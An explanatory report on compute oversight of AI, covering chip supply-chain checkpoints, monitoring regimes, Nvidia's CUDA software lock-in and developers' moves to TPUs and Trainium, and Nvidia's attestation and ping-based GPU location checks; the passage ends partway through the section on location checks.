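# Software Ecosystems and Foundry Access as Levers for Compute Oversight

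## What compute oversight depends on

Compute oversight means supervising advanced AI by monitoring the computing power, or compute, that it uses. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, need very large amounts of compute to train a model and additional compute to run it for users. This compute comes from physical machines that somebody has to build, ship, house and power. Governments already base rules on compute. In 2022 the United States began requiring licences to export powerful AI chips to China. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk", which brings extra legal duties, once its training has used more than a set amount of compute. Some researchers want to go further, up to treaties that would let states inspect one another's data centres.

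Amounts of compute are usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on numbers such as 3.14. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these steps it performs each second. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of enforcement proposals, points out that a compute threshold, above which a legal duty applies, can use either unit.

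Chips differ in speed, so the research group Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second (arithmetic on numbers stored in eight binary digits) by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calls this an imperfect proxy because real performance can differ from the specifications on paper.

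An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so ten thousand of them at full speed would reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold, in a little under twelve days. A real training run would take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

### From a chip design to a training run

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. It changes hands many times between its design and its first training run. Some of these transfers are checkpoints, where someone outside the AI developer can see, record or refuse the transfer. On the most common route, an Nvidia accelerator goes to a cloud company's data centre, where a developer who doesn't own it uses it to train a model.

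Nvidia designs the chip but relies on outside suppliers for every phase of manufacturing, according to its *2026 Annual Report*. The first supplier is a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. Nvidia uses Samsung and Taiwan's TSMC, the largest foundry. The foundry makes the processor dies on silicon wafers, so it knows whose design it is producing and how many wafers the customer has ordered.

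The dies need fast memory beside them to be useful for AI. Accelerators use a stacked kind called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The three firms that make it, SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung, all supply Nvidia with memory. A packaging process called CoWoS, developed by TSMC, then joins the dies and memory into one accelerator. Orders for HBM and CoWoS are better evidence of AI chip production than wafer orders, because makers of phone and computer processors use the same advanced wafer lines. According to Epoch AI, the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) consumed over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply by value in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. A large order for both CoWoS and HBM is therefore almost certainly for accelerators.

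Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble and test the final products. Nvidia's direct customers include server makers, system integrators and distributors, so its invoices don't necessarily show the building where a chip will run. If the servers cross a border, an export authority may also see them and can refuse the export. In February 2026 the US government licensed small shipments of Nvidia's H200 accelerator to specific customers in China, on condition that the chips were first inspected in the United States.

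The data centre is harder to hide than the stages before it. It needs planning permits and a grid connection, and satellites can photograph its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, the size of the cluster in the calculation above. Smaller sites may go undetected.

The last is the cloud company, which owns the accelerators and rents them out. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers, the largest data-centre owners (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), control about two-thirds of the world's compute. Neoclouds, newer firms such as CoreWeave whose business is renting out accelerators, add to the supply. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent from both kinds of company (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users*, 2026). The cloud company knows who the customer is, how many accelerators they have and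 for how long, and it can end the service, but it does not automatically know what they are computing.

### Why compute looks governable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for compute oversight that many later proposals rely on, starting with the importance of compute to AI development. The compute used to train notable AI systems doubled roughly every six months, a 350-million-fold rise over thirteen years. The computing power a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the rise came from developers buying more chips. Frontier developers therefore need unusually large computers. Sastry and colleagues concede that training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, and that better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute.

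They then argue that governing compute is feasible because of four properties.

Compute is *detectable*. A cluster of 20,000 H100s fills an industrial building and draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. Sastry and colleagues note, however, that an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that developers might learn to spread training over many small sites. Finding the building also does not identify the model inside it, since most data centres run other work as well.

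Compute is *excludable*. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, by unplugging it if necessary, and two users cannot both use the same second of its computing time. Information is harder to control. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed, because a published method is very easy to copy.

Compute is *quantifiable* because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed and memory. Sastry and colleagues distinguish a cluster's capacity from the compute used for a particular model, and note that methods for calculating the latter were not fully standardised. A regulator may know a data centre's exact capacity but still have to rely on the developer's account of how it was used.

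Compute comes from a concentrated supply chain. In 2020 TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for advanced chips (10 nanometres and below), and Samsung had the rest. Nvidia had over 90% of the market in data-centre GPUs.

The paper rated compute high on all four properties, and rated data, algorithms and human talent high on none. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief for policymakers, *Verification of Frontier AI*, repeats almost every point of the argument.

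The evidence that chip manufacturing is concentrated has held up better than the evidence for chip design. Koopmanschap and Barten wrote in 2026 that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and has no rival of comparable scale in packaging, that three firms make HBM, and that the Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. The design figure is weaker because it counted only GPUs. It left out custom accelerators, which a company designs, or has designed for it, mainly to use itself or rent out. Epoch AI's sales estimates now cover Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei as well as Nvidia. There are still few factories, but more companies can now bring them a serious AI chip design.

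Sastry and colleagues identify three uses for compute in governing AI. *Visibility* is knowing who develops and deploys advanced AI. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, served this purpose by requiring companies to report the location and total computing power of large clusters. *Allocation* is influencing who can build what, for example by subsidising compute for public-interest projects or slowing the overall pace of AI development. *Enforcement* is the ability to respond when someone breaks a rule. The paper's examples include hardware that limits how many chips can work together and training runs that need several parties' consent.

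The three uses require different kinds of checkpoint. A foundry's order book or an electricity bill may be enough for visibility. Enforcement needs someone who can withhold compute, and so does allocation when it means more than a subsidy. The paper, whose authors disagreed about which of these policies were desirable, also warns of threats to privacy, leaks of commercial secrets, and too much power in the hands of whoever controls the chips. It recommends exempting small-scale computing.

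### Tracking, declaring, inspecting

Proposals and laws turn these ideas into three kinds of monitoring regime, which ask about the chip, the model and the building.

A tracking regime records where accelerators are and who holds them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a chain of custody that documents who is responsible for each advanced chip. If a chip goes missing, the last holder is blamed, which gives each firm a reason to check its customers. Random audits would probably suffice, because a frontier training run needs so many chips that a large diversion would show up in a sample. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) extends tracking upstream to components, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds random visits to chip factories to look for unregistered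 production.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to a mixture of smaller firms and unknown owners. It could place only 15% of the 20.2 million in identified facilities. Chips' owners are thus much easier to identify than their locations, and knowing either does not establish what the chips are used for. Ownership can also be a misleading guide to who uses the chips. Google rents out much of its compute or assigns it to other internal work, so its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, cannot use all of it.

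Under a declaration regime, the developer adds up the FLOP used to train a model and tells a regulator if the total passes a threshold, which the EU's AI Act sets at 10²⁵. Such a regime needs no list of chips and covers models trained on any hardware. Its weakness is that the developer holds nearly all the evidence. The UN Scientific Advisory Board outlines a version in which developers would notify their government or an international body before a large training run, and the compute provider would check the notification before granting access. This check requires a provider separate from the developer.

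The most demanding regime sends inspectors into data centres under an agreement between states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), for example, proposes that governments gather AI chips into monitored facilities and give inspectors continuing physical access. Once inspectors are in the right building, they can work without a seller's or a landlord's records. But finding the building requires tracking, and the inspectors need instruments to determine what an unfamiliar chip is computing. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the international proposals depend on such mechanisms, including on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of what a training run did, and none yet exists at "governance grade". The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that experts disagreed widely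 about verification hardware that rival states could rely on. Optimists expected production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, and pessimists thought it impossible.

### What a design still lacks

All three regimes apply to working accelerators. A company with a finished chip design has no compute until a factory makes the chip and software makes it usable. Both dependencies give outsiders leverage that differs from control over the chip itself.

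Foundry access gives leverage over chips that have not yet been made, but not over the millions of accelerators already in service. Nvidia reports lead times of more than twelve months in periods of shortage, and it has paid premiums and deposits to secure capacity. Its filing also lists the risk that a foundry may prioritise a competitor's orders. When orders exceed capacity, TSMC's decisions about which orders to fill first affect who can train large models and when. Governments can also use this dependence on foundries. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, US policy on H200 licences requires a showing that exports to China will not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers. Koopmanschap and Barten think states could also halt production altogether in an emergency, because there are so few plants and nobody could build a frontier chip factory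 in secret today.

After a chip leaves the factory, its usefulness depends on software. Researchers write a model in a framework, and libraries and a compiler translate it into instructions for the chip. A driver connects the chip to the computer's operating system, and firmware, a low-level program, runs on the device itself. For Nvidia's chips, the centre of this software stack is CUDA, a proprietary platform introduced in 2006. Nvidia counts over 7.5 million developers who use CUDA and the company's other tools, and more than half of its engineers work on software. A chip with excellent specifications can go unused if it lacks a comparable stack.

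A vendor that supplies drivers and firmware could, in principle, update chips it has already sold so that they report their location or block some uses. Owners can try to refuse the update, and those that write their own software stack don't rely on an outside vendor for updates. Control through software is therefore strongest over customers who depend on a vendor's software, while control through foundries extends to everyone who needs advanced chips and can't make them themselves.

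Vertical integration, in which one company holds several links of the chain, changes which companies are involved at each of these points. Google designs TPUs, runs them in its own data centres and trains its own models on them. It still pays Broadcom as a design partner, a firm that helps turn a customer's design into a manufacturable chip and often orders it from the foundry. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's Trainium chips come from its subsidiary Annapurna Labs, with outside support from firms such as Marvell and Alchip. Integration can replace a sale or rental, which leaves a record with a second company, with an internal transfer. It can also simplify a regulator's work, since one company then holds records that several would otherwise hold. Compute oversight therefore depends on which checkpoints remain when one company holds several links.

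## Nvidia's CUDA and the developers who moved off it

Customers who depend on CUDA struggle to leave it because engineers have spent almost two decades tuning every layer of the software stack for Nvidia's hardware. Some AI developers have moved much of their work to other chips anyway, but only a few companies can afford to.

### The layers beneath one line of code

The top layer, the framework, supplies the standard parts of a neural network. The most popular framework is PyTorch, which Facebook (now Meta) created in 2016. According to a Ukrainian news article, *Google приєднався до Amazon у атаці на Nvidia* (Сизов, 2026), PyTorch's developers built many of its functions specifically for Nvidia's GPUs because those were already the usual hardware for AI research. The article cites an estimate that 85% of AI applications use PyTorch. The main alternative is Google's JAX, which runs on Google's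 TPUs.

Below the framework, a compiler merges small operations into larger ones, assigns each result a location in memory, and translates the program into lower-level code. Small programs called kernels then do the arithmetic on the accelerator. On a GPU, thousands of threads execute a kernel in parallel. Engineers tune the most heavily used kernels by hand so that each thread's data is in the chip's fastest memory.

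Few researchers write kernels for ordinary matrix arithmetic, because Nvidia supplies them in a library called cuBLAS. Another Nvidia library, NCCL, moves data between GPUs. The driver and the firmware are at the bottom of the software stack. Only Nvidia can change the firmware, because its GPUs accept only versions the company has digitally signed.

Other chips have counterparts to most of these layers.

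| Layer | Nvidia GPUs | AMD GPUs | Google TPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch, JAX | PyTorch, JAX | JAX, PyTorch |
| Compiler | PyTorch's compiler, XLA | PyTorch's compiler, XLA | XLA |
| Languages for writing kernels | CUDA, Triton | HIP, Triton | Pallas |
| Matrix arithmetic | cuBLAS | rocBLAS | XLA generates the code |
| Communication between chips | NCCL | RCCL | XLA, over Google's own network |
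| Driver and firmware | Nvidia | AMD | Google |

The most common compute-heavy operation in a language model is matrix multiplication, C = A × B. Suppose A holds 8,192 tokens (pieces of text), each represented by 16,384 numbers, and B is a 16,384 × 16,384 matrix of weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Each entry of C needs 16,384 multiplications and about as many additions, so the whole product takes 2 × 8,192 × 16,384 × 16,384, or about 4.4 × 10¹² FLOP.

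To spread the work over eight H100s, a developer can give each one an eighth of the columns of B. Each GPU then computes an eighth of C, which takes about 0.55 milliseconds at the chip's peak speed. The next step of the model may need all of C on every GPU, in which case each one has to fetch the other seven pieces, about 235 megabytes at two bytes per number. Over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs in the same server, an H100 can receive 450 gigabytes a second, so the exchange takes about 0.52 milliseconds. If the GPUs were in different servers, on a network that gave each one 400 gigabits a second, it would take 4.7 milliseconds.

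Even in the better case, the chips spend as long exchanging results as computing them. Engineers therefore overlap the two, sending the first blocks of C while the GPU is still computing later ones. On Nvidia hardware, most researchers never see this process. They write one line for the multiplication and a few more to say how to split it, then cuBLAS computes the blocks and NCCL exchanges them.

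Neither library exists on a TPU. Google's compiler, XLA, generates the code for both jobs. A team that uses only standard operations can rely on XLA, but a team that wrote its own CUDA kernels has to rewrite them in Pallas, JAX's kernel language, because they won't run on a TPU. Even with Google's newest software, the kernel layer is still specific to TPUs, according to the *AI inference glossary* from SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry.

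Developers who move to Google's TPUs also need to retune the size of their models' attention heads, the parts that relate tokens to one another. In *TorchTPU*, Basile, Ko and colleagues (2026), who work on the project at Google, write that they often see models with a fixed head size of 64, while current TPUs multiply matrices most efficiently at 128 or 256. Because the head size is part of the model's architecture, a team that wants the full speed of a TPU has to choose it before training starts.

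The networks also differ. Eight H100s in a server exchange data through switches, so any GPU can reach any other at full speed. TPUs connect to their neighbours in a two- or three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap round, and data for a distant chip passes through the chips in between. The best way to divide B over eight GPUs may therefore work poorly on a grid of TPUs.

XLA also works best when every chip runs the same program. PyTorch programs often differ slightly between chips, for example because one process does extra logging. When the length of the input changes, XLA may have to recompile the program, which can stall the chips.

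The new version also has to give correct results, and correctness is hard to define. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which a chip adds numbers affects the last digits of the sum. Two correct implementations of the same matrix multiplication can therefore give slightly different results. If a model trains a little worse on the new chip, its developers have to work out whether rounding or a bug is responsible.

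### The licence and the network

Nvidia doesn't charge for CUDA, but it sets conditions on its use. NVIDIA's *EULA* (2026), the end-user licence agreement published with CUDA release 13.3, covers the programming tools, the main libraries and the driver. Nvidia last updated the terms in January 2026. Developers may use CUDA to build applications only for systems with Nvidia GPUs. They also may not decompile the output of the CUDA tools to translate it for another company's hardware.

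Nvidia's CUDA licence bans translation layers, which convert the instructions of a finished program built for Nvidia GPUs so that it runs on another chip without the source code or a port. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software* traced the wording to the licence installed with CUDA 11.6 and later versions. The licence installed with versions 11.4 and 11.5 did not include it. The apparent targets were ZLUDA, a translation project in which Intel and AMD had both taken part, and some Chinese GPU makers.

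The clause covers the output of Nvidia's tools and does not ban all CUDA code from other chips. The agreement leaves developers the rights to their own applications, so a company that has its source code can adapt it and compile it with AMD's tools. On paper, Nvidia has blocked the option that would cost a customer almost nothing but still lets customers port their source code, which takes engineers.

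The CUDA licence also requires users to give Nvidia information it reasonably requests to verify that they comply, and it bars uses that US export rules prohibit. Nvidia may end the licence if it decides to stop providing CUDA in a country, and users must then stop using the software and destroy their copies. On paper, Nvidia can therefore withdraw the most widely used AI software from a whole country, but an installed copy keeps working after the licence ends, and someone who runs smuggled chips has little reason to worry about a breach of contract. Licence terms also can't locate a chip, which is one reason for the interest in technical measures such as Nvidia's location-checking software.

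Moving off Nvidia can require new network hardware as well as new code. Nvidia controls NVLink, so a customer who replaces the GPUs usually has to replace the connections between them too. In the example above, the exchange between GPUs took nine times as long over the ordinary network as over NVLink. In 2025 Nvidia began to let other companies' chips use NVLink, in systems that also contain Nvidia parts. Many owners link their servers with InfiniBand, an open standard whose dominant supplier, Mellanox, Nvidia bought in 2020. AMD's accelerators can run on InfiniBand or Ethernet, so the network between servers is easier to keep, although its tuning is harder to carry over because Nvidia develops NCCL together with its own GPUs, switches and network cards.

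### Routes away from CUDA

Google's answer to CUDA is XLA. Most of Nvidia's stack gives the programmer fast routines to assemble, while XLA takes a description of the whole computation and works out how to run it, including when each chip should start sending data. Programs written in JAX, which was designed to work with XLA, can run on TPUs or GPUs, and the compiler handles much of the splitting across chips. But most developers write in PyTorch, so to use JAX they have to rewrite their models and do without much of the code that other researchers publish.

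Google tried to spare developers this in 2020 with PyTorch/XLA, which ran PyTorch programs through its compiler. Simpson (2026) acknowledges its failings in *Introducing TorchTPU*. Developers had to mark by hand which regions of their code XLA should compile, and compilation was very slow. PyTorch/XLA lacked PyTorch's normal "eager" mode, which runs each operation as soon as the program reaches it so researchers can inspect the result. It also fell behind as PyTorch's community added new tools for splitting work across chips.

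Google began building the replacement, TorchTPU, with Meta's PyTorch team in mid-2025 and released it as open source in October 2026. In principle, a developer can run a model on TPUs by changing "cuda" to "tpu" in the code. TorchTPU's eager mode groups operations into larger chunks before sending them to the chip, and Basile and colleagues measured a gain of 50% to more than 100% over running them one at a time. By the October release, the team had checked that the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, ran without changes. Some of Google Cloud's largest customers were already using TorchTPU for training.

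Simpson cautions that changing one word does not give peak speed, since a model's sizes and its division across chips may suit a GPU. In April, Basile and colleagues were still working to reduce recompilation when input lengths change and to supply precompiled kernels so that the first run would start faster. The remaining gap may not matter to a team that wants to run or adapt a common model, but losing a few per cent of speed is very expensive when training on tens of thousands of chips.

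Amazon released similar software for its own Trainium chips in the same week. Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon challenges Nvidia's software advantage with new tool* that this software, TorchNeuron, runs PyTorch code after a basic configuration change. It came out as a public beta, which suggests that Amazon doesn't regard it as finished. According to Сизов, Amazon is also contributing code to PyTorch that separates its functions from Nvidia's chips. If that work succeeds, it could matter more than TorchNeuron, because every other chip maker would benefit. Meta no longer controls PyTorch alone, having handed the project to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation, in 2022.

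Triton, which OpenAI released in 2021, works at a different layer. It is an open-source language for writing kernels. The programmer describes in Python what should happen to a block of data, and Triton's compiler handles details that a CUDA programmer manages by hand, such as moving data between kinds of memory. PyTorch's compiler generates its GPU kernels in Triton, and the same kernel can run on Nvidia and AMD hardware.

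But Triton covers only the work inside one chip and doesn't move data between chips. A block size that is fast on one GPU may be slow on another. On Nvidia's hardware, Triton's output still passes through Nvidia's proprietary assembler, the program that produces the final machine code. Triton doesn't help with TPUs under TorchTPU, which sends PyTorch programs to XLA.

AMD's open-source software stack, ROCm, copies the structure of Nvidia's. It includes HIP, a programming language so similar to CUDA's that a tool can convert much of the source code automatically, and RCCL, which does the same job as Nvidia's NCCL. AMD's GPUs also work in much the same way as Nvidia's, so moving code to them usually takes less redesign than moving it to TPUs.

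ROCm has lacked reliability. In December 2024, SemiAnalysis found that AMD's MI300X accelerator trained models more slowly than the H100 despite having better specifications, and its testers needed repeated help from AMD's engineers to work around software bugs. AMD has improved the software since then, and large AI developers have begun to buy its accelerators. Huawei has built a separate stack, CANN, for its Ascend chips in China.

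AI coding agents can help with every route off CUDA, because porting is tedious work whose results a computer can often check against the original. Google released agent tools alongside TorchTPU to help developers move their programs to TPUs and fix errors. There don't seem to be good public measurements yet of how much labour agents save in porting a large training system. If they save a lot, Nvidia will benefit less from other people's reluctance to rewrite code.

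### Three chip families at Anthropic

Anthropic doesn't sell chips of its own, but it has moved much of its computing off CUDA. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) of SemiAnalysis reported that most of the infrastructure used to train and run Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus consisted of TPUs and Trainium chips. They said the same of Google's Gemini 3, and rated the two models the best in the world at the time. Anthropic also uses Nvidia's GPUs, and by 2026 its suppliers included AMD, according to the news site Forkast.

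Anthropic has described the engineering only briefly. In November 2024, when it announced a further investment from Amazon, it said that its engineers were writing low-level kernels for Trainium and contributing to Amazon's software for the chip. Nvidia's customers rarely have to help build their supplier's software. In 2025 Anthropic added that each of its platforms "requires specific optimizations", and that it holds the versions of a model on different platforms to strict standards of equivalence so that users get the same quality whichever chip handles their requests.

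Anthropic wrote this in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), after users had complained for weeks that Claude's answers were getting worse. It found three separate faults. The largest was a routing error unrelated to the choice of chip. From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs, and a later change to load balancing made this far more common. At the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

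The other two arose on TPUs. On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured some of its TPU servers, and a performance optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Users who asked questions in English sometimes received Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The last fault was in XLA. To produce each token, a model computes a probability for every possible token and picks from the most likely ones. Claude computed these probabilities in a 16-bit format called bf16. The part of the TPU that processes them works in 32 bits, so XLA converted some operations to 32 bits to save time and left others in bf16.

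The two formats can rank tokens differently. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.4008 and 0.4012, the second is larger in 32 bits, but bf16 is so coarse that both round to the same number. When one operation works in 16 bits and the next in 32, they may therefore identify different tokens as the most probable. In Anthropic's system, such mismatches sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration.

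In December 2024, Anthropic noticed dropped tokens and added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. But the workaround had also been masking a deeper bug in approximate top-k, an operation that finds the most likely tokens quickly by accepting small errors among the unlikely ones. For some combinations of batch size and model settings, the operation returned completely wrong results. The bug was hard to catch because it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on.

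Claude Haiku 3.5 gave faulty answers for almost two weeks. Anthropic switched to the exact version of the operation, did more of the arithmetic in 32 bits and accepted a small loss of efficiency. It was also working with Google's XLA team to fix the compiler.

It is debatable how much of this trouble came from leaving CUDA. Nvidia's compilers have bugs too, though they have so many users that someone else has often found a bug first. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who blamed an apparent lack of unit tests (small automatic checks on each piece of code), which would be a failing on any hardware. But running on several platforms made the bugs harder to diagnose. Anthropic wrote that each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the complaints didn't point to a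 single cause. Each change to the system also needs checking on every kind of chip.

The same article quotes Philipp Schmid, who works for Google DeepMind, one of Anthropic's suppliers. Schmid called serving a model on three platforms with strict equivalence "a whole other level" of difficulty, and wondered whether the flexibility was worth the harm to Anthropic's development speed and customer experience.

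Anthropic evidently sees reason to use more than one chip supplier. It spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its commitments for future compute at roughly $800 billion. A company that needs this much compute can hardly rely on one supplier, however good that supplier's software is. Having several suppliers also gives it bargaining power. Patel and colleagues argue that the more TPUs an AI developer buys, the more it saves on GPUs.

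### The competition inquiries

Of the competition authorities that have examined this dependence, France's Autorité de la concurrence went furthest on software. In a June 2024 opinion on generative AI, it expressed concern about the industry's dependence on CUDA, which it described as the only software fully compatible with the GPUs that accelerated computing now requires. It was also concerned about Nvidia's investments in neoclouds such as CoreWeave. The possible risks it listed included supply restrictions, unfair contract terms and discrimination between customers. The opinion surveyed the whole sector and did not find that Nvidia had broken the law.

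In September 2025, China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated the country's anti-monopoly law in connection with its purchase of Mellanox, which makes InfiniBand equipment. China had approved the deal in 2020 on conditions that included a ban on forcing customers to buy Nvidia's GPUs and network products together. The finding is weak evidence about Nvidia's conduct because the regulator published few details and announced it during trade negotiations between China and the United States. Nvidia replied that it complied with the law in all respects.

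News reports in 2024 described a US Department of Justice inquiry into whether Nvidia made it harder for customers to switch suppliers or penalised those who also bought from its rivals. Nvidia responded that it "wins on merit", as its benchmark results show, and that customers can choose whatever solution suits them best.

This reply has considerable merit. Nvidia invested in CUDA for many years before AI made it profitable, and customers pay for a stack that works on the first day. The licence clause on translation is harder to defend on these grounds, since a company with better software would not need it. Customers' ability to choose also depends heavily on who they are.

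### Which developers CUDA holds

CUDA does not decide who can train frontier models. Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5 Opus were both trained mostly on chips that CUDA doesn't run on. Google could do this because it designs TPUs and writes their compiler. Anthropic's case is stronger evidence because it had to learn to use other companies' chips and still produced one of the leading models.

Anthropic could manage this and most others can't because the saving from another type of chip grows with the number of chips used, while the cost of supporting it, mostly a team of engineers, grows much less. Suppose, for illustration, that a second platform needs 50 specialists at $1 million a year each, and that the new chips do the same work for 20% less money. The team costs $50 million a year, so it pays for itself once the developer spends more than $250 million a year on compute. On Anthropic's bill for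 the first half of 2026, a 20% saving would be about $1.8 billion, or about 70 times the team's cost over those six months. A university laboratory with a $5 million budget would save $1 million, enough to pay only one of the 50 engineers.

The true numbers could be quite different, and the calculation leaves out the research time a team loses finding bugs like Anthropic's. Still, the errors would have to be very large to bring the laboratory near the break-even point.

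Universities also depend on other people's code. Most published research software is written for Nvidia GPUs, and a group that moved to TPUs would have to check or adapt each new program before trying it. Start-ups usually rent their accelerators, so they can change provider without writing off hardware, but they have few engineers to spare for kernels. A smaller state that builds a national computing centre has to serve hundreds of research groups with different programs, and Nvidia's stack is the most likely to run them all. Such a state also has the most reason of any customer to notice that Nvidia may withdraw the licence country by country.

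TorchTPU and TorchNeuron could make it easier for these users to switch, because Google and Amazon now pay for most of the porting. A start-up that adapts a popular open model may need to change only one setting, but original kernel-level work remains expensive to move. Access to the chips is also limited. For years Google offered TPUs only through its own cloud. Patel and colleagues report that it now sells them to several firms, but most small users will still have to rent them from Google, so leaving Nvidia's software would make them dependent on another chip designer.

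CUDA therefore matters less at the frontier than its reputation suggests. For a developer that can afford a frontier training run, the software team is a small part of the cost, and getting enough chips is a much bigger obstacle. CUDA has more influence on the universities and young companies where future frontier developers might come from.

The move off CUDA limits its use for oversight. A rule that worked through Nvidia's software, for example by requiring a driver to report its chip's location, would reach thousands of small users and some large ones, but it would miss most of the compute behind Gemini and a large share of the compute behind Claude. To cover those, a government would need similar arrangements with Google and Amazon, each of which has its own compiler, drivers and firmware. Anthropic also depends on those companies' software, as its wait for a repair to XLA showed. But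 Google and Amazon also rent Anthropic its computers, and Google competes with it, so a regulator would be asking Anthropic's suppliers, one of them a competitor, to help supervise it.

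## Nvidia's location-checking software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software began in 2025 as an optional tool for data-centre engineers. By the end of 2026 Nvidia was making it compulsory for some foreign customers so that US officials could check where those customers' GPUs were. Congress was close to requiring location checks on exported AI chips from any designer, and the Commerce Department had begun to restrict who could use such chips over the internet.

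### How Fleet Intelligence works

A large data centre always has some GPUs that are overheating, faulty or idle, and Nvidia built Fleet Intelligence to help owners find them. The owner installs an agent, a small program that runs on each server and streams measurements (telemetry) to a cloud service that Nvidia manages. To build the software, Nvidia drew on its experience of running hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud business.

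According to documentation Nvidia published in April 2026, the agent records each GPU's power draw, temperature, clock speed, utilisation, memory and error codes. It also monitors the server's processor, disk and network, the Nvidia driver, the CUDA software and the InfiniBand connections. The code is open source, so customers can check what the agent sends.

Telemetry alone doesn't establish which chip produced it, so Fleet Intelligence also uses remote attestation. In this process, a chip uses a secret key stored inside it to prove its identity and software state to a distant computer, called the verifier. The verifier sends the GPU a random number. The GPU takes a digital fingerprint of its firmware and settings, signs the fingerprint and the random number with its key, and returns the result. The verifier checks the signature against the chip's certificate and compares the fingerprint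 with approved versions. Because the random number is new each time, an owner can't replay an old answer.

Nvidia's installation guide, *RPM Installation*, limits attestation to Blackwell GPUs, which Nvidia began shipping in late 2024, and newer generations. Owners of older Hopper GPUs can run the agent without attestation. The Hopper generation includes the H100 and the H200, and the US government has licensed the H200 for sale to some customers in China. Monitoring Hopper GPUs depends on software that runs on a server the owner administers, so trusting the reports requires trusting the owner.

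Attestation shows which chip is replying but not where it is. News reports in December 2025 said that Nvidia's software would estimate a chip's location from the delay in the chip's communication with Nvidia's servers. This method, called ping-based location verification, works because no signal travels faster than light.

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If a trusted server, known as a landmark, sends a GPU a challenge and receives the signed reply 1 ms later, the signal can't have covered more than 200 km there and back, so the GPU is within 100 km of the landmark. In general, the greatest possible distance in kilometres is 100 times the round-trip time in milliseconds.

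Real round trips take longer than this minimum because cables bend, routers hold data briefly and the GPU needs time to sign its reply. If these delays add up to 4 ms for a GPU next door to the landmark, the check shows only that the GPU is within 400 km. Because extra delay can only make a GPU look further away than it is, a quick reply signed by the chip itself is good evidence that the chip is nearby.

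A rough location is often enough to detect smuggling to China. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there to a landmark in Singapore would take at least 20 ms. A reply in 5 ms places the GPU within 500 km of Singapore, an area that includes much of peninsular Malaysia and part of Sumatra but no part of China. A second landmark narrows the area. A GPU within 100 km of Singapore and within 250 km of Kuala Lumpur must be in Malaysia, because no part of Singapore is that close to Kuala Lumpur.

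Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimates that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That distance adds only a third of a millisecond to a signal's round trip. The method therefore can't reliably tell two neighbouring data centres apart, which matters when an export licence names a particular customer at a particular address. Voltgrid News also reports a warning that an attacker with enough money and skill could fake a chip's location.

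### An optional tool becomes compulsory

Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as an optional service and denied that its GPUs contained hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. The denial had a commercial purpose, because foreign buyers may avoid a chip that they believe an American company can watch or disable. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* reported that by May 2026 the service was free to owners of Hopper, Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin GPUs.
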